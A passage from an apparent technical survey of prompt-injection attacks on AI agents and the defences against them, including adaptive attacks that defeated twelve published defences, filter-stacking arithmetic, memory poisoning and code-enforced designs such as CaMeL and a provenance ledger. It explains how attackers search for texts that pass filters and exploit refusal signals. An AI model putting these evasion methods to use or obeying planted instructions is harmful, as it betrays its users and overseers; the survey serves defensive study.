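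*MemoryDojo* (2026) tests memory poisoning over a series of sessions, each of which can draw on memories from earlier ones. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences which check an entry before saving it are much weaker against attacks that go beyond a plainly false entry. Its harder cases include entries that mislead only in combination, just as individually permitted tool calls can combine into an attack.

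### What a check on the whole sequence needs

To stop the salary theft, the program needs to record where data came from. It would label the list as confidential when the agent reads it, apply the same label to the copy, and refuse to share any folder that contains the copy. Code outside the model can enforce these rules. It is hard to decide how far the label should spread, because anything the model writes after reading the list might contain part of it. Labelling only exact copies would let the agent share a paraphrase of the list, but labelling every later document would stop it from sharing even a harmless project plan.

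Labels that separate the user's instructions from untrusted content would not stop STAC, because its requests come from the user. Comparing the system's state before and after a call could help. In the ZIP example, the comparison would show that no copy of the document remained.

A budget limits the total effect of many small actions. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to £500 each without approval. An attacker can split £3,000 into six payments that each pass, but a daily limit of £1,000 stops the third. The limit has to apply across sessions, or the attacker can get around it by starting a new session. It would interrupt a run of legitimate invoices at the end of the month, and it would not stop the salary theft, which takes only three calls.

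Detecting delayed attacks requires examining activity across sessions. Chu points out that planting malicious content looks like a normal memory write and using it later looks like a normal read, so neither session's log shows the attack. Each memory entry therefore needs to carry a record of its source until the agent uses it. Checking only the tool that saves memories is not enough, because agents also store text when they summarise long conversations or turn past experience into reusable procedures. Many current logs lack the detail needed to trace these attacks. Chu cites an audit benchmark in which every agent framework lost at least 30 per cent of the evidence needed to trace causes.

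Checking combinations of calls also creates many more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a harmless task takes 50 calls, and a check wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the items it examines, with independent errors. If it examines single calls, about 0.5 per cent of such tasks raise a false alarm. If it examines all 1,225 pairs, the figure rises to about 11.5 per cent, and if it examines every group of three, to 86 per cent. A record of where data came from reduces the number of false alarms, because the check has to compare only the calls that handled the same data.

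False-alarm rates are hard to find. Chu notes that most published evaluations of agent defences omit them, and STAC's comparison of defences covers only attacks. Some newer monitors follow whole sequences. Li and colleagues report that one, MAGE, greatly reduced the success of recorded STAC attacks, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who changes the plan in response.

Li and colleagues also recommend asking for confirmation before destructive actions, but if the user is the attacker, the request has to go to someone else.

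## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attack texts may do little against someone who rewrites the text after each failure. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on twelve defences. The designers' own tests had shown attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

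Spotlighting, DataSentinel and MELON were among the defences that failed. The other nine tested were two more prompt-based defences, three methods of training a model to resist attacks, and four filters that scan text for attacks.

### How the attackers searched for a text that worked

The study covers attackers with three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and calculate how each change to the input affects the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see either the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs or just the finished reply.

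All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack calculates which changes to the text would make the harmful output more likely. Such attacks are still unreliable on language models, so the group used one against only a single defence.
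- In reinforcement learning, the method used against DataSentinel, an attacking model sees the response and a score after each attempt. Training then moves it towards the attempts that scored best.
- The automated search used against Spotlighting and MELON has one language model rewrite the most promising earlier texts and another score the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
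- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The group used AgentDojo for both the search and the contest. The search covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, set in a simulated Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. Contestants wrote the text that the agent would find in a tool's output, and shorter texts scored more points. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live but did not know whether a defence was running.

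For each defence, the group chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, so the results do not rank the defences. It also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against them.

### Models trained to resist injection

MetaSecAlign, the specially trained version of Llama, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks (5 per cent in Nasr and colleagues' own run), but the search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. It took a median of 37 queries, more than the 14 needed against ordinary Llama but still very few.

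StruQ trains a model to take instructions from only one part of the prompt. The reinforcement-learning attacker got the model to print a chosen phrase in every case tested, mostly with text that imitated a system message. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests from its own user, also failed every time.

Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition. Image models trained on a fixed collection of attacks resisted few others. They gained meaningful resistance only when every round of training generated new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only to the kinds of attack generated in training. DataSentinel's training also generated new attacks as the model changed, but its simulated attacker could produce only gibberish. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more ambitious version of this training, in which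 an attacking model learns through self-play to find weaknesses that OpenAI then tries to repair before release.

### Filters that scan incoming text

Three of the four filters are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed |
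|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone adjusted it to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

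Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes. One contained an invented company policy requiring staff to log calendar changes by deleting a particular file. A filter that checks only the note cannot detect that the policy is invented, and blocking all such notes would block many real ones.

The contest shows that an automated search can miss attacks that people find. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search had one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two had less success than the search.

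### How much feedback and how many attempts

Even when an attack failed, the attackers' search in this study had access to the agent's output and, against filters, to the filter's decision and confidence. By contrast, someone who emails a stranger's agent usually sees nothing unless the attack works.

Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether a defence works at all, rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

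The search is a reasonable test of whether a defence can be broken at all, but it may overstate the danger to a system that limits attempts. In every combination of model and defence tested with the search, at least half of the successful searches needed 13 queries or more. On GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the search succeeded in 49 per cent of scenarios, but the median successful search took 82 queries, so by that point it had succeeded in only about a quarter of scenarios. A provider that blocked an attacker after ten failures would have stopped most of these searches.

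But the limit counts only attempts that reach the defended system, and an attacker can rehearse elsewhere, as with EchoLeak. How well this works depends on how similar the rehearsal is to the real target. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents, then took attacks that had succeeded in one simple agent program and replayed them against the same models in Claude Code and Codex. Only 102 of 456 replays (22 per cent) succeeded. An attacker who rehearses on the wrong program may therefore lose most of the benefit, though one who can buy the same product as the victim will probably lose much less.

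### When two layers miss the same attacks

The usual answer to a leaky filter is to add another. Suppose that filters A and B each miss 10 per cent of attack texts. The share that gets past both is:

P(passes A and B) = P(passes A) × P(passes B | passes A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the share of texts that pass B among those that have already passed A. If the filters err independently, this share is 10 per cent and the pair misses 1 per cent. If every text that passes A also passes B, the share is 100 per cent, the pair misses 10 per cent, and the second filter adds only false alarms.

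Real filters probably lie in between, and even a modest overlap in what they miss makes the combined miss rate much higher than independence would predict. Suppose 5 per cent of attack texts read so much like normal office mail that they pass any filter, and filters judge the rest independently. If each filter still misses 10 per cent overall, two together miss 5.3 per cent and three miss 5.0 per cent, compared with 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent if all errors were independent. Adding more filters cannot bring the miss rate below the 5 per cent that pass them all.

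The four filters in the study were likely to share weaknesses, since three of them had the same basic design and were trained on broadly similar examples. For one calendar task, Nasr and colleagues print a text that got past each filter, and all four texts present a harmful email as a small administrative step connected with the event. They did not test whether a single text gets past all four filters. They report that their attacks also got past combined filters, but give no separate figures for them.

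Its results do show the effect of placing a filter in front of a model that is also trained to resist attacks. Each cell below gives the search's success rate and the median number of queries.

| Filter | Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 queries | 96%, 37 queries |
| PromptGuard | 99%, 22 | 95%, 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94%, 22 | 94%, 61 |
| Model Armor | 82%, 22 | 82%, 70 |
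| PIGuard | 61%, 45 | 64%, 93 |

Replacing ordinary Llama with the trained model hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, whichever filter was in front of the model. But it raised the median number of queries roughly two- to threefold.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the chance that a randomly chosen text passes every layer. An attacker who adapts instead keeps trying texts until one passes them all. For this attacker, the product indicates how long the search will take, and a low product does not mean the search will fail.

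One way to reduce the overlap is to give each layer different information. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) gave a text-cleaning filter a description of the agent's intended task. Its protection rate was 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for an existing filter given only the user's current request. If the description says the agent plans travel, for example, the filter has a basis for removing an instruction about personnel files, even a politely worded one.

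### What a refusal tells the attacker

An attacker needs far fewer attempts if the system reveals which layer blocked each one. Suppose two independent layers, a filter and the model itself, each let through one text in ten. If every failure looks the same, the attacker has to find a text that passes both at once, which takes 100 attempts on average. If an error message identifies the filter, the attacker can work on the filter alone first, which takes ten attempts on average, and then keep the wording that passed and vary the rest until the model complies, which takes another ten.

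With four such layers, an attacker needs an average of 10,000 attempts to beat them all at once, but only 40 to beat them one at a time while keeping earlier progress. The same reasoning applies to guessing a canary one byte at a time. In practice the reduction is smaller, because a change meant to make the model comply can trigger the filter again.

A confidence score is even more useful to an attacker than a plain refusal because it shows whether the latest change brought the text closer to passing. The search in Nasr and colleagues' study had access to the filters' confidence scores, which may partly explain why it needed so few queries.

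A provider can hide which layer refused a request by always returning the same message after the same delay and recording the details only in a private log. But then a user whose harmless document triggers the filter won't learn what to change. Hiding the layer also doesn't help if the attacker can download the filter. Anyone can run Protect AI's classifier on their own computer, so an attacker can find a way past that layer offline, without making any attempts the provider could count.

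### Defences that made some models easier to hijack

Adding a defence does not always help, even against fixed attacks. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with four types of planted text and 576 scenarios per model. Without a defence, attackers hijacked the models in 82 to 100 per cent of scenarios. They then tried six defences on three of the models.

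Qwen3-14B was the most resistant of the nine, at 81.9 per cent. All six defences made its result worse, raising the figure to between 83.0 per cent (when the program repeated the user's request after the untrusted text) and 88.7 per cent (with Spotlighting). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the model.

The smallest increase is six scenarios out of 576 and could easily be chance, but the increase for Spotlighting is probably too large for that. The rate also rose to 86.5 per cent with a keyword filter. It is harder to see how a filter could make a model more vulnerable, so some of the differences may come from variation between runs. The other two models started so close to 100 per cent that a defence could hardly make them worse.

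Prompt-based defences looked better in the *INFUSE* comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested five defences on five models, using attacks and tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit rule to follow only the user's task, repeated after every tool output | 14.3% |
| Labels around each piece of untrusted text | 25.7% |
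| Paraphrasing of untrusted text by the model | 41.9% |
| Separate guard model (two tested) | 43.8% and 44.0% |

The repeated rule worked best, but its effect on ordinary work varied widely. The share of tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 17 on Gemma-3-12B. Paraphrasing made two of the five models slightly easier to attack. The averages are approximate, because some defences covered fewer tasks than others. The attack texts were also fixed, so the 14.3 per cent measures how well the rule handles ready-made attacks and may be a poor measure of how well it handles an attacker who rewrites a text to get around it.

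In the same study, these fixed texts succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time against ordinary Llama and 7.8 per cent of the time against a MetaSecAlign model of the same size. Nasr and colleagues' search defeated the same kind of model in 96 per cent of scenarios. The two results are compatible because training can stop most prepared attacks and still delay a determined attacker by only a few dozen queries.

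Nguyen and colleagues also adapted two systems that use code to restrict what an agent may do. Neither measurably reduced the attack success rate, and with one of them the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5 to 27.1 per cent. They limit this finding to their own command-line adaptations. Many of the attacks asked only for a small change to a project file, such as turning on a debugging option, and a rule that lets the agent edit the project is likely to allow that too.

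Zhu and colleagues had more success with probes that read the model's internal activations as it takes in a tool's output. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless cases, the probes caught 86 to 100 per cent of hijacks, depending on the model. A probe does not judge the wording directly, so it and an ordinary filter may fail on different texts. But the group trained and tested each probe on the same four types of attack, and did not try texts designed to evade it.

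### Current success rates by number of attempts

Developers have started to publish how often injections succeed after repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in November 2025 the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. The single-attempt figure is about nine times the 0.5 per cent that Dziemian and colleagues measured for the same model, probably because their contest counted every submission, including weak attacks.

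If the attempts had been independent, a 4.7 per cent chance of success on one attempt would have grown to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The actual figure after 100 was 63 per cent, which suggests that in some situations nearly every attack text fails, while in others one soon succeeds. An attacker who is failing may then do better to move to another target than to keep trying.

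Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer benchmark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, and it covers 28 scenarios with 1,130 attack patterns. The older benchmark had become too easy for Claude models.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
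|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 20.0% |

Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers can practise without limit against a model like Nemotron because its developer publishes the weights.

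The best models have clearly improved a lot in a year. But the benchmarks rely largely on prepared attacks, and a person who studies one application may do better. The security company PromptArmor says on the page for its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that its attacks have succeeded against frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

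The type of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that no injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI had said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

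### The case for defences that only raise the cost

Defenders can accept all of these results and still keep their filters. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most people who plant malicious text on web pages will not run hundreds of experiments first.

Companies also rarely depend on one measure. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says a well-trained model, probes and Claude Code's automatic permission checks together reduce the success rate of injections to about zero. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar combination at Microsoft. The article also treats Anthropic's earlier success rate of 1 per cent for injections as a meaningful risk, which is right for an agent that reads thousands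 of pages a day.

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how much an extra layer helps. On coding tasks, according to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. About 30 per cent of the texts that fooled the model therefore also got past the safeguards, which is the conditional probability in the formula above. The benefit seems to shrink when the attacker can try repeatedly. For Opus 4.6 and the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

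This is why defenders consider it so important to limit attempts. Suppose a provider bans an account after five failed attacks, and each attempt succeeds independently at the 2.09 per cent rate. Each account then gives the attacker a 10 per cent chance of success, so one success takes ten accounts on average. If a new account costs £20 in fees and effort, the attacker pays about £200 per success, compared with about £65 without the safeguards. That is enough to deter attacks on an agent whose secrets are worth £50, but not on one that can approve a £10,000 payment.

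The calculation also assumes that the provider notices every failure and can trace it to an account. This fits an attacker who talks to the agent directly. But someone who plants text on a web page has no account with the victim's provider, and the page stays up after each failure for the next agent to read.

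## Checks enforced by code outside the model

Filters and specially trained models lower the success rate of planted text, but an attacker who can keep rewriting it usually finds a version that works. Because a model will sometimes obey planted text, other defences use ordinary code to limit what the model can then do. These limits also prevent the agent from doing some of what users ask for.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

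Much of the later work builds on CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which splits an agent into two models. The privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a conventional program that runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

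*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-line plan that shows how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the team's general channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. An attacker has posted a message in that channel that gives a false address for Bob and tells the agent to send out the payroll file.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
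2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the channel's messages in a variable. The privileged model never sees their contents.
3. The second line passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has to return an email address. The instruction about the payroll file has no effect, because this model has no tools and the program has no line that opens the file. But the model may return the attacker's address.
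4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything the program computes from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before running the third line, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that examines the tool call and its labels and either allows or denies it. If the policy accepts only recipients from a trusted source, such as the user's own request, the interpreter refuses to send the message.

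The fixed program protects the choice of actions, and the labels protect the values used in them. Labels that record who may read a value could also have stopped the salary theft in the earlier example.

In Bob's case, the policy would block the message even if the channel contained only his real address, because it checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The user would have to type the address or approve the message.

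### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attacks. The agent completed 49 tasks. CaMeL's policies blocked another 26, and in the remaining 22 the program the model wrote did not do what the user wanted. The policies blocked 8 of the 16 banking tasks and 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, but only one of the 20 travel tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues expect that a stronger model would write better programs, and it probably would, but it would still have to satisfy the same policies.

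In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with a wider range of models. They set no policies, so only the fixed program protected the agents. They used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding policies could only have blocked more tasks.

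CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's output before any output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the exact output format to every tool's description, which a developer needs to do only once for each tool.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each works as designed.

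In their example, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not change the coordinating agent's program, because that agent's privileged model never received the database text. But the program put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated this as a user's request and wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the data to the attacker.

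The group calls this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into an instruction and named variables. The instruction may not include anything derived from a tool's output. That data travels in the variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model cannot read. The interpreter enforces the separation and passes on the labels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases per model. The table shows the attack success rates.

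| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded when CaMeL ran in each agent relied on boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these attacks but lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

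These were benchmark attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so we can't tell from this test how much the strongest models would gain against an attacker who adapts. The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that an attacker's text can't add an action, however it is worded, if it never reaches a model that chooses actions.

### What CaMeL does not stop

An attacker can still put false content into an action that the program permits. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to a named manager. The program reads the calendar, passes the entries to a model without tools for formatting, and emails the result to the manager's address. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the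 whole message. The manager might receive a false schedule, or a request for money that seems to come from the user.

The program can also leak data through its choices. Suppose it reads private notes and then opens one web page if they mention a merger and another if they do not. Someone who can see which page it opened learns whether the notes mention a merger. Labels that follow only data do not stop this leak, because neither request contains any text from the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a leak of this kind, in which an injected answer makes the program's choice of branch match a secret value.

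A choice between two branches reveals at most one bit. Leaking a random password of 16 lower-case letters and digits would take at least 83 such choices, and the attacker can only use branches that the program already contains. The interpreter could close this channel by labelling every action in a branch with the source of the value that selected the branch, but it would then block harmless tasks more often.

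CaMeL's protection depends on its policies, and each policy checks one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this limit with an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules and one unsafe program for each. One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer, and another requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. A simplified version of CaMeL stopped only the program that violated a rule about untrusted data. It missed the other six, which had steps missing or in the wrong order.

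Their extension, CaMeLoT, stopped all seven. Before any tool runs, it converts the program into a diagram of its possible states and checks every path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model with a request for a corrected program. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the group chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT also can't check facts that exist only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

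The user is another weak point, because developers often respond to a blocked action by asking the user to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. At the rate in the Haiku test, an agent that performs 20 harmless tasks a day would interrupt its user for about five of them.

### A secret key that the model never sees

A developer can use the system prompt to tell a model to follow only text that carries a secret key, but the model can ignore that instruction. The key gives much stronger protection if a program checks it and the model never sees it. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a key this way in a method called decode-time provenance binding.

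This defence targets instructions hidden in images. An attacker can conceal text in the pixels or metadata of a logo in an email signature, where a filter that scans only text won't find it. When one of the agent's tools extracts the text, the agent may pass it on to other agents as ordinary output.

All tool calls go through a layer of code that holds a secret key and keeps a ledger the agents cannot edit. The layer uses the key to calculate an HMAC, a value based on both the key and a message. An attacker who changes the message cannot calculate the new value without the key.

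One algorithm runs each time a tool returns a result:

1. It looks up which earlier results the tool used.
2. It labels the new result untrusted if the tool is a decoder, such as a program that extracts text from images, or if any earlier result it used was untrusted. Otherwise, it labels the result trusted.
3. It calculates an HMAC over the content, the tool's name, the label, the origin and the list of earlier results.
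4. It saves all this in the ledger. If the result is untrusted, it also marks the agent's current context as tainted.
5. It gives the agent a reference to the ledger entry.

The other algorithm runs before every critical call, such as sending an email, making a payment or exporting secrets:

1. It finds the ledger entries for the call's inputs and for everything they depend on.
2. It recalculates each HMAC and blocks the call if a value does not match or an entry is missing.
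3. It blocks the call if any of these entries is untrusted.
4. It blocks the call if the context is tainted, even if all the inputs look trustworthy. An authorised person or policy can clear a particular result in advance, and the layer records this.

Yocam and colleagues state the resulting invariant, a condition that should always hold. No critical call runs if an untrusted decoded result is among its inputs or has entered its context, unless someone has cleared that result. The invariant rests on four assumptions:

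- The key never leaves the layer.
- The list of decoders is complete.
- Every critical call passes through the layer.
- The layer records everything that each call depends on, including messages between agents.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can forge a label only by producing the correct 256-bit HMAC without the key. Altering the message changes the whole HMAC unpredictably, so the attacker cannot work it out one byte at a time, as they could with a fixed stack canary.

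A valid HMAC does not prove that a label belongs to the data behind an action, because a hijacked agent could attach a genuine trusted label from an unrelated result. Yocam and colleagues removed the parts of the design one at a time to see which attacks each one stopped.

| Part removed | Ordinary attack | Genuine label from another result | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
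| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| HMAC | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Ledger | Blocked | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Labels on decoder output | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Check before critical calls | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Within one system, the ledger stopped the attacks even without the HMAC. The HMAC key mattered only when a label went to another system, which had no ledger to compare it with.

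The main test used 24 hidden instructions, combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of disguising the wording. All 24 succeeded without a defence, and 15 got past each of two text filters. None succeeded against the new method or against a simpler system that tracked labels without a key. The zero success rate was almost certain in advance, because the rules block any critical call after a registered decoder has run.

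One of three legitimate tasks failed at first because it used an invoice number that a tool had read from an image, but it worked once someone had cleared that number. The attack succeeded when the group left a decoder off the list. The HMAC calculations took about 17 microseconds per critical call, compared with about 11 milliseconds for one decoding call.

A larger gap is that the method labels only the output of decoders as untrusted. If an ordinary mail tool returns an email with instructions in plain text, the algorithm labels the email trusted. A developer could add the mail tool to the list of decoders, but then reading one email would block every later critical call in that context until someone cleared the email.

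### A check in code that still depends on wording

In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (PCFI), Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) also put a program in front of the model. The program ranks the parts of a prompt by authority, with the system prompt first, then the developer's instructions, the user's message and finally retrieved documents. Lower-ranked text may not override higher-ranked text.

PCFI checks the user's message and the documents in three stages. It scores suspicious phrases, removes markers that imitate a more privileged role, and blocks text that matches a list of forbidden patterns, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions.

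PCFI caught all 100 attacks in a test, raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests and took a median of 0.04 milliseconds. Alam and colleagues warn that the test was small and its attacks were not very varied. The test also measured only whether PCFI intercepted a request, not whether a model would have obeyed it.

PCFI's rules run in ordinary code, but they are not a hard barrier against injection because they depend on how the attacker phrases the text. The email in EchoLeak read like a normal office request, and such a message may contain no forbidden pattern. CaMeL's interpreter and the ledger from Yocam and colleagues check where data came from before an action runs, so rephrasing the data does not help the attacker.

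### Six design patterns

Developers can get some of the same protection without building a full interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | Tasks it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Those where the next step depends on a result |
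| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Those that need a new plan partway through |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Those that need to compare the documents' full text |
| Dual LLM | The privileged model refers to untrusted values only by name | Those where the planner has to read the text itself |
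| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Those whose steps nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its final answer | Those where the answer depends on the request's exact wording |

Map-reduce can contain an attack by restricting what a model may return after reading a file. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file can get itself included in the email, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice.

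Some of the six patterns protect better than others. Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute both leave the false-schedule attack possible, and neither helps if the user pastes hostile text into the request. Context minimisation addresses some attacks of that kind, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. If the program turns the customer's request into a database search and then deletes the request, the model writes the quote without the customer's argument in its context.

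Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the six patterns to ten kinds of application. Four suited an assistant that searches and organises files, but only the dual LLM pattern suited a software engineering agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

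- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

Meta's examples show what an agent loses under each choice. A travel assistant reads the web and has the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before every booking and may not open web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems works without interruptions, but only on material from trusted authors.

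An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might research a subject on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This works only if the switch is one-way and covers every outgoing channel. In EchoLeak, for example, the browser sent the data out by loading an image.

Long-term memory creates a similar problem, because the rule applies to each session separately and a poisoned memory can carry an attack from one session into the next. To prevent this, the developer has to either count saving a memory as a change or treat everything read from memory as untrusted.

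Meta acknowledges that some useful agents do not fit the rule, such as background processes for which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that the rule does not prevent less serious effects of injection, such as false information in an answer.

### Making the designs more flexible

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents to respond to what they find. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another and summarises both. The user would probably welcome this, but a fixed program written for the original request might stop after the first issue.

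The agent's permissions also have to change with the task. An agent needs permission to write in the comment box to post a comment, but not to summarise the same issue. The developer of an ordinary app knows its purpose, so they can set its permissions beforehand. An agent's task isn't known until the user types it, so another program or model has to work out the permissions from a short and often vague request. Clearing the agent's context before each new task makes this process safer, but the agent loses what it learned from earlier tasks.

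*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a variant in which the privileged model writes the program one line at a time instead of all at the start. Tool results stay in variables, as before. But the dual-LLM pattern offers no solution when the untrusted text specifies the steps.

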